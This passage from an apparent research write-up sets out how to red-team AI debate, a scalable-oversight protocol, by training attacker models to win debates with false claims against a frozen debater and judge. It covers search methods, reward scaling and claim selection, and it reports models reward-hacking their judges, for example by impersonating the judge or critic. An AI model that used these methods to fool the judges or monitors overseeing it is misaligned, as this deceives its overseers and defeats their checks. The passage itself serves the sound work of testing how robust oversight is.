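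Several methods try to learn from groups in which every attempt loses. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every win an advantage of +1 and every loss −1, regardless of the rest of the group. A group of losses then pushes the model away from all of its attempts, which on average raises the chance that at least one attempt in a later group succeeds. But that average push is tiny when wins are very rare. A method by He and colleagues adds invented reward values when calculating the group's average and standard deviation, so that every attempt in a losing group gets the same negative advantage. This raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points on their maths benchmarks.

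*HPO* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and reduces the weight of losses, because they greatly outnumber wins when rewards are rare. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explores adding samples from another source to groups with identical rewards. This last approach may suit an attacker best, because it can learn more from one lie that works than from a hundred failures, which rule out only a few of the things that don't work. The tester could take these samples from the dishonest debates used to give the attacker practice at lying.

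### What more votes and judge probabilities add

Finer-grained rewards make identical scores less common. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the reward is the average of eight independent verdicts. Suppose a judge would accept one lie 5% of the time and another 20% of the time. With one verdict on each, both lies get zero in 76% of cases, which leaves the attacker unable to tell which is better. With eight verdicts, the better lie gets at least one favourable verdict 83% of the time and the worse one 34% of the time. Averaging also shrinks the random error by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight, without changing the expected reward, so the optimum stays the same.

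Eight votes add little information if the judge is nearly certain. If an attacker raises a lie's chance of acceptance from 0.1% to 0.4%, the lie will almost always get zero votes both before and after. The tester may be able to detect the improvement by reading the probability that the judge assigns to each verdict. If the judge reasons before deciding, this probability depends on the reasoning it wrote, so the tester should average readings from several samples. GRPO rescales reward differences within a group, which can magnify trivial ones.

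The scale of the reward matters too. Kim and Lee convert the verifier's probability p to log(p/(1 − p)) before comparing solutions. On this scale, raising a lie's chance of success from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as raising it from 10% to 53%. That helps an attacker whose lies almost always fail, but it also changes the optimum, since the attacker can get a large reward for small improvements to lies that will still almost certainly fail. A tester could start on this scale and switch to plain probabilities once some lies begin to succeed.

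Partial credit can also reward attacks that fail under the final scoring rule. The critics in the Google DeepMind runs learned to quibble about the wording of problems, which occasionally won them a few votes but rarely a majority. If the tester counts a lie as successful only when most verdicts favour it, an attacker trained on average votes may learn lies that never count. The last stage of training should therefore use the tester's rule.

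### Comparing truth and lies on the same question

The attacker's choice between truth and lies depends on how much better one pays than the other. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure this with the agent score difference (ASD). The same model argues for the right answer in one run and for a wrong answer to the same question in another. If p_T is the probability that the judge gives to the right answer in the first run, and p_F is the probability that it gives to the wrong answer in the second, then

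ASD = log p_T − log p_F

In the paper's example, the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, so the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they come from separate runs. They do when identical debaters speak simultaneously, since swapping their sides leaves the judge with the same debate. In a best-response attack, the attacker and the frozen debater are different models, so the tester has to run the debate with the attacker on each side.

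Judge accuracy can be high just because the debater usually argues for the correct answer, and the pairing corrects for this. In a small test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge that believed everything Claude said would be more than 90% accurate, but its agent score difference would be zero because it would also have believed Claude arguing for the wrong answer.

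Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school maths questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used a version based on the Brier score, which avoids infinite values when a probability is zero. Their formula simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F), so its maximum is 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. A lone argument with no opponent scored 1.23, about the same as a judge that heard no arguments. When the judge could question a lone adviser, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37. The liars were models following prompts, and the researchers suggest that future work look at the worst cases as well as the average.

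They also model how the difference affects what an agent does:

P(truth) = exp(ASD/β) / (1 + exp(ASD/β))

Here β is a temperature that sets how randomly the agent chooses. If we treat the 70% and 20% from the invented example as judge probabilities, the difference is 1.25, and with β = 1 the agent tells the truth 78% of the time. As β approaches zero, that rate approaches 100%, which is the rate for the fully trained attacker with the pure win reward.

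To apply this to a frozen debater, a tester can train two attackers from the same starting model with the same budget, one that always defends the truth and one that always lies. The log version depends only on the ratio of their win rates, so 70% and 20% give the same difference as 7% and 2%. The tester should report both win rates as well as the difference.

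## May the attacker choose which false claim to defend?

The tester can assign the attacker a false answer, let it choose any false answer to a given question, or let it choose the question as well. The main attack should let the attacker choose its answer but not its question, because a deployed proposer has about that much freedom. Attacks with assigned answers are also worth running, because an attacker that chooses its own answer may win with claims that are ambiguous or nearly true.

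### Three levels of freedom

| What the attacker chooses | What its success rate estimates |
|---|---|
| Its arguments only | How often the debater loses to a typical lie |
| Its answer and its arguments | On what share of questions the attacker can find a lie that wins |
| The question, its answer and its arguments | Whether any lie wins at all |

Here w(q, c) is the attacker's chance of winning when it argues as well as it can for the false claim c on question q. If the tester assigns the claim for each question, the test measures the average of w over those assignments. If the attacker chooses the claim and always chooses the best one, the test measures the average over questions of the largest w for each question. If it can also choose the question, the test measures the largest w across all questions and claims. The invented figures below show how much these three results can differ.

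| Question | Assigned false answer | Second false answer | Third false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| B | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 90% | 10% |

An attacker restricted to the assigned answers wins 10% of its debates. One that chooses its answers wins 47%, and one that also chooses the question wins 90%, all against the same debater and judge.

The tester has similar options for an attacking critic. The tester can tell the critic which flaw to allege in a correct answer, let it allege any flaw, or also let it choose which correct answer to attack.

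### Which level matches deployment

The two answers in the original debate game may agree, so its rules never force anyone to lie. Irving and colleagues add that, at test time, developers can stop once the model has answered, without running the debate. Users would then choose the question and receive an answer that the model chose.

The theory gives a liar the same freedom. In a debate with one statement from each side, the first debater can be sure of winning on question q if

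∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

that is, if there is some statement x that the judge H accepts whatever the reply y. A frozen debater doesn't give every possible reply. If it always answers x with r(x), the attacker only needs an x for which H(q, x, r(x)) = 1, and such an x may exist even when every false statement has a good refutation. Assigning the answer limits the search to the statements that support it.

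Irving and colleagues' example of counting prime numbers shows why it matters who chooses the false claim. Alice states how many primes there are up to some large number, and gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. They repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. A perfect Bob will find Alice's error wherever she puts it. But a frozen Bob might be bad at finding errors in one part of the range, and if the tester chooses where the error goes, they may never put it there.

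Letting the attacker choose the question is useful even though users choose the questions in deployment, because a deployed model answers a great many and could lie only on those where it expects to succeed. Suppose one question in 10,000 has a lie that wins. A test on 500 random questions has only about a 5% chance of including such a question, while a model that answers a million will receive about a hundred. An attacker that chooses its own questions can look for these rare cases directly. The tester should report this attacker's win rate separately from exploitability as defined earlier, which averages over a fixed set of questions.

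### From assigned answers to open proposals

Earlier debate experiments usually assigned each debater an answer to defend. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the "best distractor", the wrong option that annotators considered most tempting. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* ran the same kind of test.

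In one transcript from the self-play experiment, two copies of the trained model debated why a family was travelling through space, and each used a quotation that doesn't establish the motive. One had to argue that the family were missionaries who wanted to colonize planets, and it quoted a character who looked forward to having many children there. The other had to argue that they wanted to make money, and it quoted the grandfather's remark about his hundred million dollars.

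The judge was right in 77% of the self-play debates, averaged over training checkpoints, so the distractor won about 23% of the time. This rate covers only one distractor per question, and no debater had trained specifically to beat a frozen opponent. The annotators chose the distractors without debate in mind, and another wrong option might have been easier to defend before a judge who saw only quotations.

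The experiment gives some reason to think the choice of claim matters a great deal. Because some positions are easier to defend than others, the researchers compared models' skill by running each debate twice, swapping the sides the second time. A model won if the judge's average confidence in it across the two debates was above 50%. This compares debaters fairly, but it cancels out the differences in how easy claims are to defend, which an attacker would want to exploit.

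In another comparison, the judge read arguments for both answers, written by models that had not seen the opposing case. It was right 75% of the time, barely less often than with debate. The story's evidence for each answer seems to have mattered more than refutation, though these models had been trained to persuade without an opponent. If that holds elsewhere, an attacker may gain more by choosing a well-supported false claim than by arguing better for a poorly supported one.

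More recent experiments let at least one debater choose which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues describe an intermediate format from 2024, in which Kenton and colleagues let one debater choose its position and made the other oppose it. Elasky and colleagues' own 2026 protocol assigns no positions, although debaters can't change sides once the debate starts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also lets the proposer choose its answer.

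In these open formats, a false claim normally appears only when the proposer makes a mistake. The debaters that Elasky and colleagues used could solve 61% to 74% of the problems alone, so roughly 26% to 40% of their proposals were probably wrong. Nobody had selected those wrong answers for being hard to refute. A best-response attack needs a proposer that looks for such answers. Google DeepMind's runs showed that telling the proposer to lie isn't enough.

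### How much a choice of claims can add

Suppose that each false claim beats the frozen debater with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k claims succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2% and k = 50, this is about 64%. A debater that resists 98% of assigned lies could therefore lose on most questions to an attacker that chooses which lie to defend.

The true figure is probably lower, because claims tend to succeed or fail together. Two wrong answers to a maths problem may depend on the same invalid step, and if the debater can refute one, it can probably refute the other. Some questions are also harder for the debater than others. In each row of the next table, the average claim wins 2% of the time.

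| How the fifty claims are related | At least one wins |
|---|---|
| All fifty are independent | 64% |
| They form ten independent groups, and the claims in a group win or lose together | 18% |
| On a tenth of questions each claim wins 20% of the time, and on the rest none ever wins | 10% |
| All fifty win or lose together | 2% |

The third row is an instance of a general rule. If p varies between questions, averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over them always gives less than putting the average p into the formula, because the curve flattens as p rises. (In principle, claims could also succeed in place of one another, which would push the figure above 64%, but it is hard to see why they would.)

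*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that correlation between claims could be strong. The lone proposer impersonated the judge or the critic in about 90% of its responses 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. If an attacker relies on a single trick like this, having fifty claims to choose from is little better than having one.

In the same experiments, reward from an AI judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than reward from the answer key did. The team suggests this may be because a judge's exploitable errors are much the same on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each. Nobody has measured how strongly the success of different false claims against a frozen debater is correlated.

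### Finding a winning claim and recognising it

The 64% is the chance that at least one of the fifty claims would win, but the attacker still has to choose that claim. If it picks one at random, it wins 2% of the time, the same as if the tester had assigned the claim. The attacker also has to choose before it sees the reply. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, Alice should lose if she answers Bob's case for Bali by switching her proposal from Alaska to Hawaii.

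Suppose the attacker screens claims with a test that passes 80% of the winners and 10% of the losers. Out of fifty claims, the test passes on average 0.8 winners and 4.9 losers. An attacker that picks at random from the claims that pass will win about 14% of the time, which is seven times 2% but far below 64%.

An attacker can learn from training which kinds of claim tend to win. It can also rehearse each claim against a copy of the frozen debater. Arcadia Alignment's nested best-of-N procedure does this by sampling critiques of every candidate proposal. The tester should state whether the attacker could rehearse during the final test, because a deployed model might not be able to.

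Rehearsals can mislead if debate outcomes are partly random. If each of the fifty claims has a 2% chance of winning, debating each one once will produce at least one win on 64% of questions, but the winning claim is no better than the rest. The tester should replay the chosen claim several times in fresh debates. If the claim wins 2% of the replays, the attacker was lucky, and if it wins 60%, the attacker has found a real weakness.

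### What assigned claims and free choice each leave out

If the tester assigns the claims, the attacker may never get to defend the most defensible false claim on a question. Assigning the most tempting wrong answer helps only if the tester can predict which false claims this debater and this judge will fail to catch. Multiple-choice questions restrict the attacker further, because it can't invent a wrong answer that suits its argument.

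Assigning the false claim has an advantage when some lies matter more than others. For example, developers may want to know whether a model could convince a judge that a program with a backdoor is safe. An attacker that chooses its own claims will avoid this one if a trivial falsehood wins more often, so the developers might not learn the answer.

An attacker that chooses its own questions can also be drawn to ones whose answers are disputable. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the prompt told the proposer that every problem was solvable, yet even late in debate training the proposer occasionally declared a problem flawed. Critics raised doubts such as whether the numbers in a problem should be real or complex. Such an attacker could look for questions where these complaints work, or where the answer key is wrong. QuALITY records how many annotators thought each question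 was answerable, and researchers have used this to remove doubtful questions. A tester should filter questions in a similar way before the attack begins.

Near-truths are harder to deal with. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used, an answer counts as right only if every cell of the grid is correct, so an attacker could defend a grid with one wrong cell. On their programming problems, it could defend a program that fails on one rare input. The wrong cell may hardly matter, but a saboteur might deliberately write a flaw that appears only on rare inputs. Throwing out every near-truth would exclude some serious lies, so it is better to count near-truths separately.

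Free choice also makes the attacker's gain harder to interpret, because the gain may come from better arguments or from claims that are easier to defend. To separate the two, the tester can have the ordinary self-play opponent defend the attacker's chosen claims. Suppose the ordinary opponent wins 9% of debates with assigned claims and 25% with the attacker's claims, while the attacker wins 31% with those same claims. Then 16 points of the attacker's 22-point gain come from the choice of claims and 6 from its arguments.

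### Reporting the results

The tester should report how often the attacker wins with one fixed false claim per question and, for several values of k, how often at least one of k false claims wins. The tester should also report how often the attacker wins fresh debates with the single claim it selects from those k. If this last rate is much lower than the second, winning lies exist but the attacker can't reliably recognise them.

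Each rate should also be broken down by type of claim. These figures are invented:

| Type of false claim | One fixed claim wins | At least one of ten wins |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | 2% | 6% |
| Omitted case | 4% | 15% |
| Disputed reading of the question | 12% | 40% |

Pooling all thirty claims would give a success rate of at least 40%, with most of the successes coming from disputed readings. Developers who saw only that rate might train the debater to refute mathematical errors when they should be rewriting the questions. The tester should define the claim types before the attack, and whoever sorts the claims should not know which ones won.

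## How hard must the attacker search before a failed attack means anything?

A failed attack is strong evidence of a sound debater only if the search would probably have found a weakness had there been one. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that the frozen debater has a serious weakness. If the search finds such weaknesses 80% of the time, a failure lowers that chance from 50% to 17%. If it finds them only 20% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 44%, a change hardly worth running the attack for. No fixed number of samples or training steps makes a search good enough, so the tester has to measure how often the search finds known flaws. Reinforcement learning should be the main method, because sampling finds only what the attacker already tends to write.

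### What each kind of search can find

| Method | Access it needs | Lies it can find | Common reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (best-of-N) | Replies from the frozen debater and scores from the judge | Those the starting model already writes fairly often | The pool is too small |
| Prompt search | The same, over many rounds | Those the model can write once told how | Chance differences between prompts mislead the search |
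| Reinforcement learning | The same in far larger numbers, and control of the attacker's weights | Some that the starting model almost never writes | The attacker never wins, so it has nothing to learn from |

These methods all work without the frozen debater's weights. With the weights, though, the tester can start the attacker from a copy of the debater and run the debater locally. Access to the weights can also reduce the compute needed for planning. When Timbers and colleagues attacked their replica of AlphaZero, the attacker planned ahead by drawing the replica's moves from its raw network. In the actual games, the replica also searched before moving, so the attacker planned against a faster, weaker version of its opponent.

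Access to the judge matters more for sampling. Best-of-N has to rank many candidates, so it works best with the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

If the starting model writes a winning lie in 10% of its attempts, sampling 50 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one. The chance falls to 39% if the model's success rate is 1%, and to 5% if it is 0.1%. Reinforcement learning can find rarer winning lies than sampling because each update makes successful statements more common, and later attempts build on them.

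Prompt search falls between the two. The tester, or another model, writes instructions for the attacker, runs some debates and keeps the instructions that win most. It can bring out lies the model rarely writes unprompted, but comparing two prompts takes many debates. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, for example, the longer prompt produced 18 successful lies and the shorter one produced 12, in about 200 runs each, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

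### A best-of-N search, step by step

Arcadia Alignment used nested sampling in 2026 to approximate debate training without changing any weights. For each question, the search works as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as proposer, writes 50 solutions.
2. The same model, as critic, writes 50 critiques of each solution. In the longer version of the debate, it also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
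3. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, reads each finished debate and says "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The debate's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
4. The researchers work backwards through the debate. They favour the rebuttals with the highest scores, then the critiques with the lowest, which gives each solution a value. They then favour the solutions with the highest values.
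5. They compare the favoured solutions with ground truth.

"Favour" has an exact meaning here. Best-of-n draws n items from the pool, allowing repeats, and keeps the best. If the N items in the pool rank from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of keeping the item of rank r is

(r/N)^n − ((r−1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that every draw has rank r or lower, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below r. With a pool of 50, a single draw is the best item 2% of the time. The best of 10 draws is the best item in the pool 18% of the time and one of the top five 65% of the time. The critic's ranking is reversed because its best critique leaves the proposer with the lowest score.

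The formula lets the researchers adjust how hard each player searches without generating new text. The invented scores below show why the critic's search effort could matter.

| Solution | Score after critique 1 | Score after critique 2 | Score after critique 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |

The proposer does better with the wrong solution when the critic is unoptimized, because a solution's value is then its average score. If the critic always finds its best critique, the value is the solution's lowest score, which favors the right solution.

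To attack a frozen critic this way, a tester would leave the critic unoptimized, keep only the false solutions in the pool and raise n for the proposer.

### What the search found in each domain

Arcadia Alignment tested programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and formal proofs from miniF2F in the language Lean.

| Domain | Proposer optimized against the judge alone | Effect of adding a critic | Effect of adding a rebuttal | Debate compared with giving the proposer more thinking |
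|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Win rate rises, accuracy falls | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises | Debate does better |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises | Debate does better |
| miniF2F (Lean) | Signs of judge hacking | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls | More thinking does better |

In all three domains, once a critic was present, optimizing it made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy. The researchers don't consider this conclusive, because their estimates become noisier as the critic searches harder, and the noise could hide a small benefit.

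The average also hides differences between problems. Optimizing the critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, where a stronger critic could work out a specific input that makes the program fail. On at least one other problem, even the optimized critic couldn't find such an input, and optimization made the result worse.

One of the five concerns a random walk on a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer gave a wrong formula for the average number of steps needed to visit every point. A weak critique gave 6 steps for two arms of length 1, which matched the formula, and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. A strong critique gave 4 steps for the same case and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The right number is 5, because two arms of length 1 make a line of three points with the start in the middle, and the walk takes one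 step to reach an end and then four more on average to reach the other. The strong critique was therefore right about the formula but made an arithmetic mistake. Best-of-N can select such a critique because it picks whichever one most convinces the judge, even if the calculation is wrong.

The researchers chose the 28 questions in the main experiments because Sonnet 4.6 solved them in 5% to 60% of its attempts. Another 30 randomly chosen questions showed similar trends. To save money, the researchers gave the debaters no hidden reasoning, so critics often raised and withdrew several false objections before finding a real flaw. By then, the judge had reason to distrust the critic. The judge answered in a single word, though letting it reason on LiveCodeBench changed little.

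The most important limit for a tester is that the search treats every question separately, so a trick that works on one question doesn't become more common on the next, whereas in training it would.

### What the searches cost

The full tree takes about 52,500 debater calls per question. Arcadia Alignment estimates that these calls cost about $500 at Anthropic's batch prices, plus about $3 for the judge. Running the full tree on all 28 questions would cost about $14,000.

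Rebuttals account for 50,000 of the calls. Attacking a frozen critic in a two-turn debate takes only the 50 solutions and up to 50 replies to each, which is about 5% of the calls, or roughly $25 a question at the same price per call.

For comparison, Wells and colleagues put the cost of a 100-step debate training run at about $250, or about half a cent per debate at 512 debates per step. The prices aren't directly comparable, because they trained a small open-weight model and the best-of-N search used a much more expensive one. The $500 search also covers only one question, whereas the training run produces a model trained on many questions that can debate new ones. At $250 each, the minimum of six attacks suggested earlier would cost about $1,500, but attacking a frontier model would cost far more.

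### Does the critic have to keep learning?

In the best-of-N experiments, optimizing a proposer against a frozen critic worked about as well as optimizing both sides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, concluded nearly the opposite, because its runs with frozen critics did no better than a lone proposer.

The frozen debater can't learn during a best-response attack, so the disagreement over whether static critics hold up as well as trained ones strongly affects what a tester should expect. If they do, most attacks on a frozen critic should fail. If they don't, a long enough attack should usually succeed, and a short attack that fails is weak evidence that the critic is robust.

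One possible explanation is that there was too little optimization. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions is mild compared with a full training run. The Arcadia Alignment researchers suggest that a stronger critic may help only once the proposer starts to exploit the static one. In some of their experiments, accuracy was starting to fall at the highest settings, which may be an early sign of such exploitation.

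The search method could matter as well. Suppose a frozen critic never objects to some trick, such as the impersonation that Google DeepMind's lone proposer learned. Training can teach the attacker to use the trick on every question, and the critic then loses many of them. Best-of-N can use the trick only on questions where at least one of the N sampled responses already contains it.

The static critic in the best-of-N experiments was also stronger than it sounds, because each solution's value was its average score over all 50 critiques. In a follow-up analysis posted under the Arcadia Alignment results, a commenter found that averaging over extra critiques and rebuttals helped a lot, while picking out the strongest ones helped very little, except on LiveCodeBench debates with rebuttals. In Google DeepMind's main runs, each solution received only one critique, which the judge read eight times.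 If the frozen-critic runs worked the same way, the proposer could have earned reward whenever that one critique happened to be poor.

The domain may have contributed too. A critic can refute a program with one failing input, or a grid with one wrong cell. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the judge had to decide whether the final answer to a maths problem was right, even if the reasoning was flawed. A critic that found a bad step had not shown that the answer was wrong, and checking the answer might require solving the problem again. A static critic probably does better where one concrete example can prove an answer wrong.

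Both sides of the disagreement have little evidence. The best-of-N result is a null result from a small study, and the case against frozen critics is a single sentence about preliminary runs, with no figures. The amount of optimization seems the most likely explanation. To check, a researcher could train a proposer against a frozen critic twice on the same problems, rewarding it for its score after one critique in the first run and for its average score over 50 critiques in the second. If the amount of optimization explains the disagreement, both runs should start well and then deteriorate, whereas if averaging explains it, the second run should do well throughout.

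Until someone runs this experiment, a tester shouldn't clear a debater because a best-of-N attack failed.

### Why old checkpoints make weak attackers

Playing a model against its own earlier and later versions, known as cross-play, takes much less compute than training an attacker. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used matches between neighbouring checkpoints to estimate when each side stopped improving, and also reports no clear cycling between strategies.

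Cross-play can show that training is still making progress, but it can't rule out further progress, because no opponent was trained specifically to beat the model it faces.

An experiment with the seven-player board game Diplomacy shows how misleading cross-play can be. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) trained agents for the version without negotiation. They pitted one copy of a checkpoint against six copies of another and found that nearly every checkpoint beat all the earlier ones. By this measure, training was going very well. But when they built attackers to exploit the finished agents, the strongest won 48% of games against six copies of its target, while an equal player would win one in seven, or about 14%.

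### How much depends on the attacker

The Diplomacy attackers used sampled best response. Each turn, the attacker samples sets of moves that the other players might make and candidate moves of its own. It estimates how good its position would be after each combination, averages the estimates for each candidate and plays the candidate with the highest average. The attacker looks only one turn ahead and considers only the sampled moves, so Anthony and colleagues treat its score as a lower bound on exploitability.

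The strongest version drew half its candidate moves from the target's own policy and half from a network trained to imitate human players. It also used the target's own estimates of who was winning. A debate tester could similarly pool candidate statements from the frozen debater and from the same model before debate training.

The researchers also built a "few-shot" attacker, meant to resemble a person who has seen the agent play only a few times. It sampled only a few of the target's possible moves, took its candidates from the human-imitation network and got its position estimates from a separate training run. This attacker did worse as the agents trained, while the strongest attacker's success hardly changed.

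Training made the agents much harder to exploit for opponents with little information, but left them about as vulnerable as before to an opponent that knew them well. A tester who had only the few-shot attacker would see the improvement and miss the remaining vulnerability. Debate training could easily produce the same pattern, with weak attacks failing increasingly often while a serious weakness remains.

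The attacker has almost no searching to do in matching pennies, because each player picks one of only two actions. One player earns more if the choices match and the other earns more if they differ, so an opponent can exploit a predictable player. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six language models play a version with unequal prizes. To estimate how much an opponent could gain, he randomly split each prompt's replies into halves, chose the best action against the first half and scored it on the second. When the models had access to a random-number generator, the opponent gained about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of them. Against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

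Using separate halves matters because any small sample contains patterns that are only luck. If a player makes five choices by tossing a fair coin, the more common side comes up in 69% of the tosses on average. An opponent that bet on that side and scored itself on the same tosses would appear to have found a large weakness in a random player.

The failed attacks on Haiku and Luna are weaker evidence that these models resist attack than they seem. Foster collected only ten replies per prompt version from the commercial models, so the opponent had about five replies on which to base its choice of action. It could easily have chosen the wrong action against a model with a slight preference.

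The same experiment shows that an average can hide a weakness. In the version with equal prizes and no random-number generator, Gemma 4, playing the side that wins by matching, chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster listed each action first half the time, so Gemma's overall choices split evenly, as equilibrium requires. An opponent that knew only this split would gain nothing, but one that also knew the listing order would win every round and earn a third more than its equilibrium payoff. A debate attacker should likewise see the full question and prompt that the frozen debater sees, because the debater may look balanced on average yet be predictable on each question.

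### Plotting success against budget

Exploitability alone can be a crude measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to find a win. In Go, their attack beat a replica of AlphaZero however much the replica searched, but it took much longer to succeed when the replica searched more. If they had trained the attacker only as long as it needed to beat the weakest version, they would have recorded failures against the others.

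A tester should therefore plot the rate of successful lies against the number of samples or training steps. If the curve is still rising at the end, the attack stopped too early. If it rises and then levels off, that is better evidence that this method has found most of what it can. If it stays at zero, that may only mean that the attacker never got started, as probably happened in the chess attack.

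The no-opponent control helps distinguish these cases. If the attacker can hack the judge unopposed but fails against the frozen debater with the same search budget, the search was at least strong enough to beat that judge. Arcadia Alignment makes a similar argument for best-of-N. As the proposer searched harder, its win rate rose by more than 20 percentage points and, in some settings, its accuracy fell. The researchers take this as a sign that the search was strong enough to matter.

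Compute is a useful guide to how hard an attacker has searched. The chess and Go attacks by Timbers and colleagues ran for a day, using 64 of Google's TPU chips to play games and four to learn from them. The attacks on KataGo were also full training runs. A few thousand sampled debates would be a very small search by comparison.

### Planting a weakness

The most direct way to find out what a search can miss is to test it on players with known weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues did this with small games, where they could calculate exactly how exploitable a player was. Their neural-network attackers found between 86% and 97% of that exploitability in Liar's Dice and a small form of poker. In chess, the attacker still drew about 10% of its games against a player that moved at random, which should be easy to beat.

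Debate has no players whose exploitability is known, so the tester has to make some. One way is to fine-tune a copy of the frozen debater so that it never objects to a particular kind of error, such as a reversed inequality. The tester should first hand-write a few false proofs that use this error and check that they beat the altered copy but not the original. Someone who doesn't know about the planted weakness should then run the planned attack at the planned budget.

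Testing the search on a single planted weakness can be misleading. The older poker method was nearly perfect against a player that always calls because it used a hand-written rule that assumes opponents always call. It did much worse against random play. The tester should plant several unrelated weaknesses, including some that the attacker's starting model would rarely find by chance. If the search finds the common ones but misses the rare ones, its failure against the real debater is little evidence that the debater has no rare weaknesses.

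An attacker that finds planted weaknesses may still miss those that arise in self-play. Weaknesses planted by fine-tuning are probably neater, so they may be easier to find.

### Fresh questions and different attackers

The tester should train the attacker on one set of questions and report its results on another. A win on new questions shows that the attacker has learned something general about the debater or the judge. If it wins only on its training questions, it may still have found real lies that depend on those questions, so the tester shouldn't simply record a failure. Replaying the lies several times against the frozen debater would show whether they still work.

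Repeating one method with new random seeds guards against bad luck but not against a flaw in the method. Timbers and colleagues ran their chess attack three times and got similar results each time. If the attacker fails because it never wins a game to learn from, a fourth run will probably fail too.

Giving an attacker more options doesn't always make it stronger either. The same researchers noticed that the older poker method sometimes did worse when it could choose from more bet sizes, even though all its previous choices were still available. A tester should therefore vary the method as well as the seed, for instance by running reinforcement learning from two starting models and a separate best-of-N search.

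### What no wins in 300 debates shows

Suppose the finished attacker defends false claims in 300 new debates and loses them all. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)^300

If an attacker wins each debate independently with probability p, the chance that it wins none of 300 debates is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. After 300 debates without a win, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that this attacker succeeds in less than about 1% of debates like these. Showing with the same confidence that it succeeds less than 0.1% of the time would take about 3,000 debates without a win.

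The calculation assumes that the debates are independent. If the tester used 30 questions ten times each, and the attacker tends to get the same result each time a question is repeated, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 300. The upper limit then rises to about 10%.

The 1% limit also applies only to the attacker that was tested. A model that conceded every debate would also lose all 300 and produce the same limit. Training more attackers supports a broader claim, but if six independent training runs all fail, the same calculation shows only that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 39% of such runs would succeed.

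## How is a successful lie checked, and why did it win?

A successful attack produces debates in which the judge's verdict contradicts the ground-truth label. Sometimes the label is wrong, so a reviewer who doesn't know how the debates ended should recheck every recorded lie. For the lies that remain, the tester should look for a reply that would have changed the same judge's mind. More debate training may teach the opponent to give that reply, but it probably won't help if the judge ignores good replies or if nobody can work through the attacker's argument.

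### What each kind of ground truth can miss

| Ground truth | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Whether the final answer matches the recorded one | Wrong keys, ambiguous questions, and bad reasoning behind a right answer |
| Unit tests | Whether a program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | Bugs on other inputs, and mistakes in the tests |
| Formal proof checker | Whether a proof establishes its formal statement | Whether that statement means what the question asked |
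| Hidden source text | Whether quotations are genuine, and what surrounds them | Answers that depend on interpretation |
| Expert review | Whether the reasoning holds up | Errors that experts share or overlook |

An answer key covers only the final answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares the last boxed answer in each solution with a reference answer, and acknowledges that a model could reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. This matters most when the attacker is the critic. Suppose a solution contains an invalid step but ends with the right number, and the judge rejects it after the critic points out the step. This counts as a successful lie because the judge was wrong about the answer, even though the critic told the truth. A critic that wins by inventing an error in a wrong solution counts as honest. The tester should therefore record whether the attacker's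 main argument was true as well as whether the verdict was correct.

Unit tests have a similar problem, because a program that fails a valid test is wrong but one that passes every test may be wrong too. If the attacker is the proposer, most of its recorded lies will be real, though the tests may miss others. If the attacker is the critic, a recorded lie means that the judge rejected a program that passed the tests, and the critic may have found a real bug on an untested input. Running the program on that input and comparing its output with a trusted solution's will usually show whether the bug is real. More tests also help. Elasky and colleagues used CodeContests+, a set of programming problems with extra tests written by a language model. Its tests accept more correct programs and fewer incorrect ones than those in the original set.

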